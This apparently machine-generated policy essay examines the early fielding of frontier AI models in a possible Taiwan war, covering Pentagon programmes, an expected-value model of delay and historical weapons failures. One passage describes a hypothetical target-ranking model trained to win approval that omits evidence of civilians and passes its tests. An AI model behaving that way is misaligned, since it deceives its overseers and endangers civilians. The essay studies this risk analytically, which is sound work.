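# Using frontier AI models in a Taiwan war before their reliability and alignment are established

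## The war in question and the AI models already in military hands

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people on an island about 100 miles off the Chinese coast. The People's Republic of China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty obliging it to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons, and its Pacific forces plan for a war there.

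If that war comes, all three will have access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The same model can summarise intercepted messages, write computer code and draft an operations order, whereas older military software mostly does one job. A model can also work as an agent, which means that someone gives it a goal and a set of tools and lets it take many steps without directing each one. No developer or government has yet shown that these models reliably do what a military would ask of them, or that they pursue the objectives their operators intend when the operators cannot check. A war could lead forces to field them anyway, meaning to use them in operations rather than trials.

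### Forms of conflict

China could begin with actions short of an invasion. A February 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out several options for Beijing, as Focus Taiwan reported in *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. One is a quarantine or blockade, in which Chinese ships turn back traffic to the island and cut off its trade and energy until the government in Taipei makes concessions. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so the pressure would build within weeks. A blockade could also last many months, since China can tighten or loosen it at will and foreign navies may try to escort ships through. Another option is to seize outlying islands that Taipei controls, some of which lie only a few miles from the Chinese coast. That could be over in days, and it would let China test how other countries react while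 risking far less than it would by attacking the main island.

In a full invasion, China would have to carry an army across the strait and keep it supplied under fire. CNAS thought Chinese leaders would probably try this only if they had given up on peaceful unification and judged the military conditions favourable. It was also very unsure whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could sustain the operation. The landing would probably succeed or fail within weeks, but the war could continue even if it failed. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv collapsed in about six weeks in 2022, and the fighting went on for years. China could likewise fall back on bombardment and blockade while both sides rebuilt. These estimates of duration are rough, and one form of conflict can turn into another.

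The length of the war affects which AI systems forces use. In a war that lasts days, they use whatever is already on their networks, however well it has been tested. A war of many months leaves time to test new systems properly, but also time for losses to mount and for commanders to ask for systems that have not finished testing.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a war over Taiwan is. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a site where users bet mostly play money on forecasts. When the post was written, the odds of an invasion were about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author claims no expertise on China, thought the first figure perhaps a bit high, and did not think the markets counted blockades. The post's argument about timing is more useful than the odds. China's claim to the island long predates today's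 AI, so a war need not be largely about AI, as many AI forecasters assume it would be. Beijing could act before either government has thought hard about what advanced models can do. The two sides would then fight with roughly the models they have now, or the next generation or two.

### Distance, jamming and crowded seas

Taiwan is more than 6,000 miles from California. In *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, Keating estimates that drones in the Pacific need a range of nearly 2,000 nautical miles to be of much use, or at least 100 if the United States can base them nearby. Longer range makes each drone more expensive and reduces how much firepower a force can deliver in a given time. Missile stocks are limited and supply lines are exposed, so American forces near Taiwan would have to hold out for some time with the supplies they already had.

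Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has a plan for that interval, which he calls the "hellscape". Once a Chinese fleet sets out, massed uncrewed boats, submersibles and aircraft would fill the strait and delay the landing for at least a month while the main US and allied forces assemble. That account of the plan comes from 陳 (2026), in *深入解析美軍「地獄景象（Hellscape）」的技術與戰術細節*, a commentary on a Taiwanese news portal and not an official description, so its details deserve some caution. It divides the defence into four belts:

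1. Long-range missiles and drones hit the large amphibious ships as they leave port.
2. Thousands of aerial drones and fast explosive boats swamp the fleet in mid-strait, until its destroyers run short of interceptors.
3. Mines, undersea drones and shore-based missiles wait 20 to 30 nautical miles off Taiwan.
4. Short-range weapons meet whatever reaches the beaches.

The CNAS version is similar but addressed to Taipei, on the grounds that outside help could come late. Taiwan's government wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats under a proposed special budget running to 2033.

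Both sides would jam radio links and satellite navigation. In 陳's account, drones that lose GPS fall back on cameras and inertial navigation, recognise types of Chinese warship and divide the targets among themselves with no remote pilot. Jamming thus moves decisions from people to software because it cuts the operator's link to the drone. The software has to be small and specialised because it runs on a chip inside the drone.

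Frontier models need racks of servers, often far away, so a headquarters whose link to the data centre is jammed loses the model unless it keeps a copy on local machines. In a hellscape of thousands of drones, these models would therefore most likely be used in attacks on computer networks and at headquarters, which would receive more reports from the drones than any staff could read.

The strait is also one of the world's busier shipping lanes, and China has practised landings with civilian vehicle ferries, many of which it modifies for possible military use. This makes it hard to tell troop carriers from civilian ships. Suppose there are 1,000 vessels in the area, 50 of them carrying troops, and a recognition system classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 47 or 48 of the troop carriers and, on average, the same number of the 950 civilian ships, so half its alarms will be false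 even though it is 95% accurate. The same system would raise few false alarms in an area with little civilian traffic.

### What US forces already use

In December 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced GenAI.mil, a portal where military members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models. The portal offered Gemini first and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

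Officials have published several user figures that do not all measure the same thing. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million unique users after two months, and the department later put the total for the first six months at over 1.6 million. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that 1.5 million out of 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", against 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). That would mean nearly everybody who had ever logged in was logging in daily, which is hard to believe. He was more likely quoting a cumulative count. In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) attributed the latest figure, more than 2 million users in a single week, to a top department official in late September. A weekly count is better evidence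 of habit than a cumulative one, but it does not show what those people were doing.

Much of the military's use of these models is probably paperwork. The department expects its version of ChatGPT to support planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one suggested use is filling in travel forms. Other uses are more ambitious. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's GenAI task force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. That figure comes from the agent's builder and doesn't measure errors.

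Official counts of agents also need careful reading. The department has cited hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil, while its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, cited more than 100,000 custom agents in the summer, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Many may be closer to saved instructions for a repeated chore than to software that acts on its own. The task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents in July, but one official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents on the platform, and that work that took 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude took four hours on government systems.

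GenAI.mil's models are cleared for data up to Impact Level 5, the department's grade for sensitive but unclassified data. War plans and most intelligence are kept on classified networks above that level. About 1 May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies are better known for chips or cloud hosting than for frontier models. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which holds secret data, and Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The permitted purpose is very broad, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the department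 would use the tools.

Frontier models, including Claude, were already on classified systems before these agreements. Michael later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Michael said that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, including everything on Maven, the software that US forces use for intelligence and targeting.

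After an agreement is signed, more work is needed before a model can be fielded. On 27 October Michael ordered an advisory board to study how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study includes security approvals, physical facilities and how vendors get accounts. Some models are in operational use on classified networks, but the department is still working out how to bring in others.

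The governing document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It has four pillars: adoption (getting the most advanced frontier models to staff "without delay"), adaptation (fitting commercial and open-source technology to the mission), assurance (making sure systems work, stay under control and remain available) and accountability (keeping use lawful and commanders answerable). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That seems right about the emphasis, although the assurance pillar requires testing.

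### Reliability and alignment

The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". In the memorandum, reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance when conditions change, including to conditions the system wasn't meant for. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.

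The word "alignment" does not appear. The closest term is "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Steerability is a property of the controls, whereas alignment is the degree to which a system actually pursues the objectives its operators intend, even where they cannot check. Developers can steer a model strongly towards an objective that turns out to be slightly wrong.

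A model can be reliable by every measure its users keep and still be misaligned. Suppose a strike staff uses a model to rank vessels in the strait because they want to find the ships carrying troops. Its developers trained it on past cases and rewarded it whenever officers approved its nominations. It gives the same ranking from the same data every time and keeps working when sensor feeds drop out. Officers approve 98 of every 100 ships it nominates. But it was trained to win approval, which is not quite the same as finding troops. When a ferry is ambiguous, the model's summary leaves out the evidence of civilian passengers.

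A rival model is aligned but unreliable. It pursues exactly what the staff intend and reports its uncertainty, yet it confuses ferries with landing ships in haze and loses track of a fifth of all vessels when the feeds break up.

The two faults need different remedies. Testers can find the rival model's errors by running it many times in haze, and the staff can then add a second sensor or hold fire in bad weather. The approval-seeking model passes the same trials because its score is the officers' approval. Having a second copy check the first helps little, since both copies have the same flaw.

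### What counts as early

Calling fielding "early" means comparing it with some standard for a particular use. Proof of alignment cannot be the standard, because nobody has it for any frontier model, and all fielding would then count as early, even that of a chatbot that fills in travel forms. Nor can the standard be whatever current orders permit, because a waiver would then make any system timely.

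It is more useful to call fielding early when a force gives a model a task on weaker evidence of reliability and alignment than it would require for the same task in peacetime. A force would need little evidence to let a model draft a memo, since somebody reads the draft and corrects it. It would need much more for an agent acting on its own in an enemy's network or a model that nominates targets, because the harm may be irreversible and nobody may have time to check the model's work.

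Using peacetime requirements as the standard has two difficulties. First, the requirements for many uses of frontier models are still being written, so one sometimes has to estimate what a force would have required. NSPM-11 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard testing methods, but the order to make the models available "without delay" took effect immediately. Second, peacetime requirements give little weight to the harm from not having a system. A recognition system that errs 5% of the time may be poor by peacetime testing standards but still better than exhausted officers who err 10% of the time in combat. Early fielding can therefore be the right decision, depending on the alternative available at the time.

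Militaries can also field a model early without deciding to lower the standard, because they can put a general-purpose model to a new use without changing its software. Officers cleared to summarise reports with it can start ranking targets with it the same day, and an agreement for "lawful operational use" contains nothing that would obviously stop them.

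## How war changes the decision to field an unproven system

### The calculation

A force with an unproven system can use it now or spend some months testing and repairing it first. If it waits, the force loses whatever the system would have achieved in those months, but a bad failure becomes less likely once the system is in use. A simple calculation can compare that loss with the reduction in risk.

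Let d be the delay in months and B the benefit from each month of use. Let q0 be the chance of a serious failure if the force fields the system now, qd the chance if it waits d months, and L the loss from such a failure. B and L have to be in the same unit, such as lives or ships. For a war that lasts T months, with T longer than d, the expected results are:

- fielding now: B × T − q0 × L
- fielding after d months: B × (T − d) − qd × L

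T drops out when one subtracts the second line from the first, so fielding now looks better when

B × d > (q0 − qd) × L

Suppose a year of testing would cut the chance of serious failure from 30% to 10%, and a failure would do 100 units of harm. Testing then prevents 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of expected harm. In peacetime the system might bring 1 unit of benefit a month, so a year's delay loses 12 units and waiting is better. If war raises the benefit to 10 units a month, the delay loses 120, and fielding now is better unless a failure would do more than 600 units of harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for a frontier model, but the example shows how a careful force could reverse its decision about a system that is as risky as before.

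The force could also test for less than the full year, which may be worthwhile even when waiting a year is not, because testers often find the worst faults early. Suppose L is 200, the first month of testing lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, and the next eleven months together lower it by another 10. With B at 10, fielding now is better than waiting a year, because the delay loses 120 and saves only 40. Waiting one month is better than either, because it loses 10 and saves 20.

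The force can also decide never to use the system for that task. This option matters most when testing cannot lower the risk. Then q0 − qd is close to zero, and the inequality favours fielding even a very dangerous system immediately, because waiting gains nothing. The useful comparison in that case is B × T against q0 × L, which weighs fielding the system against not fielding it at all. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, gives a reason to expect such cases, since a misaligned model, like the approval-seeking one that ranked ships, can pass its tests.

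### What war does to each term

The benefit B depends on what else the force has, and war uses up proven weapons. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a news summary beside Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF's Roles*. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed thin munitions stocks and slow buying of new technology. A frontier model cannot replace an interceptor, but one that helped staff use their interceptors better would be worth more when only a third of them were left. B can also be negative if staff spend more time correcting a tool than it saves them.

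War can shorten the delay d, because engineers get priority and combat produces data quickly. Armies have often tested new systems in combat, with mixed results. A month of delay may also do more harm than the formula implies. If a landing on Taiwan succeeds or fails within weeks, a system that arrives afterwards will have missed most of the benefit.

War probably makes a model more likely to fail. An enemy jams, deceives and changes tactics, so the model meets situations that neither its training nor its tests covered. CNAS thinks hidden misalignment might surface more often under those conditions. It also points out that pressure to relax the limits on a model grows with its capability. An intelligence model is more useful with access to more data, and a cyber model with access to the open internet. If commanders grant that access in war, they will be using a less restricted system than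 the one that was tested.

War also raises the loss L. In an exercise, a model that picks the wrong ship causes embarrassment. In a war, that ship could belong to a third country, or an agent could disable a Chinese network that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. Either mistake could bring in new countries or new weapons. Suppose war raises L from 100 to 1,000 and B from 1 to 10. Testing is then worth 200 and the delay loses 120, so waiting is better again. War therefore strengthens the case for early fielding only for tasks where the benefit rises faster than the possible loss, such as sorting supply requests. The case is much weaker for an agent working alone in an enemy's network.

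The decision-maker may not count all of L. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 units would fall on the commander's own forces and the rest on Taiwanese civilians, allies and people in countries the war had not yet reached. A commander who counts only the 200 values testing at 40 and fields the system, although waiting would be better for everyone taken together. He need not be callous to do this, because he sees his own casualties every day, while a wider war is a remote possibility that others are responsible for preventing.

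Peacetime reviewers are prone to the opposite mistake of leaving out the benefit of fielding a system. A reviewer who approves a system that later fails can expect an inquiry, but one who delays a good system seldom hears about the soldiers it would have helped. Supporters of faster fielding are right that this mistake also leads to deaths.

### The race between rivals

B also depends on what the enemy does. Suppose B is 1 a month for the United States if China waits, but 10 if China fields a system of its own, because American forces without one would fall behind. The other numbers are the same as in the first example, and China faces the same choice. Each side does better to wait if it is sure the other will wait, since the total benefit of fielding is then 12, against 20 for waiting. If it is sure the other will field, the benefit of fielding rises to 120, and it does better to field.

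Neither side can be sure. If p is the probability that the rival fields, fielding is better when

12 × (1 − p) + 120 × p > 20

which is true for any p above about 7%. With these numbers, a small suspicion is enough. Both sides then field because each expects the other to. If the two systems roughly cancel out, both have taken on the risk of failure for nothing.

Reassurance could slow a race to field unproven AI models if each side would prefer to wait as long as the other did. It would achieve little if each side expected to gain from fielding whatever its rival did. Only an agreement that both sides could check would then stop them. Checking would be hard, because the same servers can run payroll or rank targets, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which they are doing.

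The argument also assumes that the rival's system works. If China rushed out a model that misread traffic in the strait, the best American response might be to wait and exploit the errors. According to CNAS, the PLA has been looking to integrate large language models into its command and intelligence systems, but that interest is little evidence of whether the result would give China an advantage. Planners on both sides therefore have to guess how well the other's system works, and they will probably overestimate it, since underestimating an enemy is riskier than overestimating one.

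### Reasons to expect less pressure

One objection is that a war lasting only weeks may end before anyone can field a new system. If the war ends before testing does, a force that waits gives up only B × T and avoids q0 × L. With B at 10, fielding the system in a six-week war brings a benefit of at most 15, against an expected loss of 30. That loss is somewhat overstated, because a system has fewer chances to fail in six weeks than in a year. Installation and training would also take up part of the six weeks, so the objection is largely right for systems that are not yet on military networks.

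A short war may leave too little time to field new models. This constraint is much weaker for models already in use, since officers can give those a new task in an afternoon. The prospect of a short war can also add to the pressure to field unproven systems in peacetime, because a force that expects the fighting to be over in weeks has to have its systems in place before the war starts.

Commanders may also distrust unfamiliar tools under fire, and an unused system brings no benefit. If a quarter of the staff use it, B falls from 10 to 2.5 and a year's delay forgoes 30 in benefit. If the network is also down half the time, the delay forgoes 15, less than the 20 that testing is worth, so waiting is better. Less use also means fewer chances to fail. But outages create another risk, because a staff that has stopped keeping its own charts is worse off when the link drops than it was before it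 had the system.

Distrust of these models may not last, because GenAI.mil is making them familiar before any war. But officers who come to trust a model by using it for travel forms will still know little about whether to trust it for targeting.

Network failure mostly affects units near the strait. Analysts and cyber operators in Hawaii or Maryland have the most use for frontier models, and Chinese jammers cannot reach their cables and power, although hackers might. The pressure to field the models early should therefore be strongest among these analysts and operators.

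### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The United States has already started to count delay as a risk in peacetime. The main document is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy, which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

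He did not define alignment. The surrounding sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant imperfect coordination inside the department. CNAS took him to mean AI alignment, which seems the more natural reading in a memo about AI models. If CNAS is right, he stated the result of the calculation without giving any of its terms. He also did not distinguish between tasks. The strategy covers both GenAI.mil and Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. L is far larger in that work than in office work.

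Several of the orders in the memo shorten d directly:

- The department's chief digital and AI officer must arrange for vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with security approvals and contracting.
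- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Acting as if at war means using the wartime value of B in peacetime. There is a case for this, since a force that waits for the first missile to start preparing will be late. But to be consistent, the memo would also have to use the wartime value of L, and it does not mention failures that widen a war. Its measures of success are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, none of which directly counts failures. In a speech the same month, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. That gives officials a reason to keep doubts about a model to themselves.

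A better argument for the 30-day rule than the slogans around it is that developers replace their models every few months, so a model put through a year-long test would be out of date by the end. But if each version is in use within 30 days, testing has to be fast or continue after fielding, and somebody needs the authority to withdraw a model that does badly.

CNAS called the strategy's urgency appropriate but expected trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI. NSPM-11 continued that urgent approach in June. According to Small Wars Journal, it dropped several layers of pre-deployment review that the Biden-era memorandum had required but kept the language on human accountability.

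### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth applied the same reasoning in much more detail on 28 September 2026, in a memo on systems for bringing down drones over American bases and other sites. Most of these systems are not frontier models. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review requests for such systems must now treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov lists among the principles behind the memo that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, which is the calculation above in words.

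*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the working rules. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If nobody acts on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers generally have 10 days for a review once they have the necessary information. The services must reuse each other's test data and may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can approve a system for a limited time or under conditions if tests point to low or manageable risk.

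These rules address the reviewer's habit of leaving out B, and the temporary approvals resemble the one-month test in the earlier example. The memo keeps some protections by reserving the fastest approvals for systems already tested and validated, and by leaving the rules on operational use unchanged. The release requires written reasons for a refusal but mentions none for an approval, which may be a weakness. Refusing now takes more effort and attracts more attention than approving, so reviewers may make the opposite mistake.

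Hegseth signed a revised version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concern lawyers. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel for the drone programmes, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

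The department could extend these rules to frontier models, but the rules would suit them poorly. A jammer is probably unchanged a year after its safety review, whereas a frontier model changes with each update and its users keep finding new tasks for it. Either nearly every update would count as a material change, and the rules would save little time, or officials would rely on test results from an earlier version of the model.

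### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, two days after he signed the first counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer for the military's scattered drone programmes. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set it up. Hegseth based his argument on Ukraine, which he believes showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants engineers to work beside operators, and he wants frontline units to have more say over what the department buys.

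Project Agincourt's leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter in October, reported in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they proposed to judge success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but a force can measure speed within weeks and may not discover imprecision until something goes wrong.

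By December the command had an approved mission but did not yet exist. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that West and Strasiser set out the next steps in a memo on 30 November. They were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December. The department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

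Accounts differ on how much the project needs from Congress. Vincent wrote that a new command of this kind needs statutory authorisation. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, although the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second account is probably right, since it cites the statute and a precedent. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority for operational testing. That could speed up testing, but it would also let an organisation whose success depends on fast fielding judge whether its systems are ready. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in late November.

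Money is a more immediate problem. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, up from $225 million, for the autonomous warfare group it planned to turn into a command, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up money depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and that its passage was in doubt. By early December that route appeared closed, according to a headline beside Defense Daily's *Officials*, an article about hypersonic weapons. Senate appropriators have offered the group an additional $3 billion, about a twentieth of the request, through the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

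If a war over Taiwan began before October 2027, the command would probably not be ready to direct any forces. But the Pentagon office behind it is already at work, and it can try out faster ways of buying systems and recommend which ones to fund. On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, also ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review.

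## What happened when earlier wars rushed technology into use

American forces have often gone to war with equipment that nobody had properly tested. The results have varied widely, as five examples show: a torpedo, a rifle, an artillery fuze, a radar aircraft and the Patriot air defence system. These cases also give real figures for quantities that were invented for the calculation above, such as how long a force takes to find and repair a fault.

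### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It carried a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the charge beneath a ship's keel. The Navy had skimped on testing in peacetime, so it went to war with an undertested weapon even though the war had not rushed the design. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because torpedoes were expensive and factories made few of them. In exercises, crews replaced the magnetic sensor with a camera and counted the test a success if the torpedo passed under the target.

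The torpedo had four serious faults. It ran about 10 feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, its contact exploder often failed, and it sometimes circled back towards the submarine. Each of the first three faults made the others harder to detect. A torpedo running far below a ship was not a fair test of the magnetic exploder. When crews corrected the depth, premature explosions became more common. When they switched off the magnetic exploder, they found that the contact exploder was most likely to fail when a torpedo hit a ship squarely.

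The depth error survived years of testing because the depth recorder used to check for it had the same error. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, explains that the depth control and the recorder both worked by water pressure and both sat where the pressure was misleading, so their readings matched. Engineers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, but they discounted the net results when the two differed. In 1938 a destroyer command in California saw torpedoes come up covered in mud from water 90 feet deep. The bureau's inspector gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

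Submarine captains reported failures within weeks of the war's start. The bureau blamed the captains, and the Navy relieved several of them of command. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked to switch it off, but their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, Cox writes, and then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired extra torpedoes. As a result, the Navy received less accurate reports when it needed accurate ones to find the fault.

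Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood used net tests in mid-1942 to prove that the torpedoes ran too deep, after Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 of them. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic exploder in June 1943. NavWeaps, a reference site, dates the repair of the contact exploder to September 1943, while Cox thinks the torpedo became reliable in early 1944. The Navy therefore took about two years to fix the torpedo.

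Nobody can count the ships that escaped because American torpedoes failed. According to Defense Media Network, American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and sank 109 ships by the post-war count, or about 13 torpedoes for each ship sunk. Some of those torpedoes were older types, however, and even good torpedoes miss. The bureau's history maintains that the Mark 14 was outperforming British and German torpedoes even before its depth problem was fixed, but the bureau was judging its own weapon. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* promises new information that would substantially change the account of the bureau's failings. Japan had tested its torpedoes against real ships and had reliable ones from the start.

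Untested precautions did harm too. The Navy made its torpedo bombers fly low and slow to protect the Mark 13 aircraft torpedo, which left the planes more exposed to enemy fire. The Japanese shot down nearly all the torpedo bombers that attacked them at the battle of Midway. Later tests showed that a low, slow drop made the torpedo hit the water at a flat angle and damaged it more.

### The M16 rifle

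American troops in Vietnam wanted a rifle to match the AK-47, and the M16 was light, fired fast and had done well in early trials. The Army then switched to a gunpowder that made the rifle cycle faster and left more residue. It also issued the rifle without a chrome-lined chamber and with too few cleaning kits, and many soldiers believed it hardly needed cleaning. Nobody had adequately tested the rifle in a jungle with this combination of powder, unlined chamber and poor cleaning.

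Spent cartridges stuck in the M16's chamber, and soldiers under fire had to knock them out with a rod, if they had one. A House of Representatives subcommittee investigated in 1967 and found that the Army had let Colt, the manufacturer, use the old powder in acceptance tests while troops were getting the new one. The Army fitted a new buffer, chromed the chamber and taught soldiers to clean the rifle, mostly between 1966 and 1968. There is no reliable count of the soldiers and Marines who died with jammed rifles. The corrected M16 served for decades, so the basic design was sound and the Army could have had a good rifle from the start.

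### The proximity fuze and JSTARS

A proximity fuze uses a small radio to detect waves reflected from an aircraft, and bursts an anti-aircraft shell when it gets close. Before the Second World War, gunners had to estimate the shell's flight time and set a clockwork fuze, and most shells burst in the wrong place. The main doubt about the proximity fuze was whether factories could mass-produce a radio that would survive being fired from a gun. The US Navy's ships badly needed protection from aircraft, so it ordered production in early 1942, after a trial in which only about half the fuzes worked.

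USS Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft with the new proximity fuze in January 1943, and the fuze became one of the most effective weapons of the war. A dud usually wasted one shell, and conventional shells missed most of the time anyway. Engineers kept test-firing samples from each batch and improved the design as production grew. A dud that fell on land could do the most damage, because Germany could have copied it, so the Allies delayed using the fuze in most land fighting until 1944.

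JSTARS is a converted airliner whose radar tracks ground vehicles over a wide area. At the end of 1990 the only two aircraft were prototypes, years from entering service. A demonstration in Europe had gone well, but nobody had used them in combat. American commanders sent both to the Gulf because they had no comparable way to watch Iraqi armour at night. Contractors' engineers flew on board and dealt with faults as they appeared. The aircraft flew 49 missions and helped to find Iraqi columns, including some retreating from Kuwait.

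A false track from JSTARS could waste a sortie, but commanders had other sources of information. No known disaster followed, and the Air Force spent another five years developing the system. The prototypes also flew in airspace that the coalition controlled. China would try to jam or shoot down such an aircraft near Taiwan, so their success in 1991 is weak evidence of how a prototype would perform there.

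### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot surface-to-air missile system was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and its batteries were meant to move every few hours. In the Gulf War it guarded fixed sites against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which it had never faced before. The Army had little else that could stop them. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery assigned to the area never fired.

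Congress's auditors traced the failure to the way the software handled time, in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software had to convert into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

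- 100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the software predicted its next position from its speed and the time of the last detection. The system then searched only a small area around that position, called the range gate. GAO calculated that after 100 hours the gate had shifted by 687 metres, which implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the slower speed given elsewhere in the audit, the shift would be about 575 metres, still enough for the system to miss the Scud.

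Israeli crews had found that the gate shifted by 20% of its width after eight hours. The system lost its target once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. GAO gives the eight-hour shift as 55 metres, so the gate was about 275 metres across. At Dhahran it had shifted by about two and a half times that width.

The Israeli data reached the Army on 11 February, and its engineers released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. The Army could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures by simple proportion, but did not. The software arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. American commanders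 had also declined to attach data recorders because they feared these would shut the system down.

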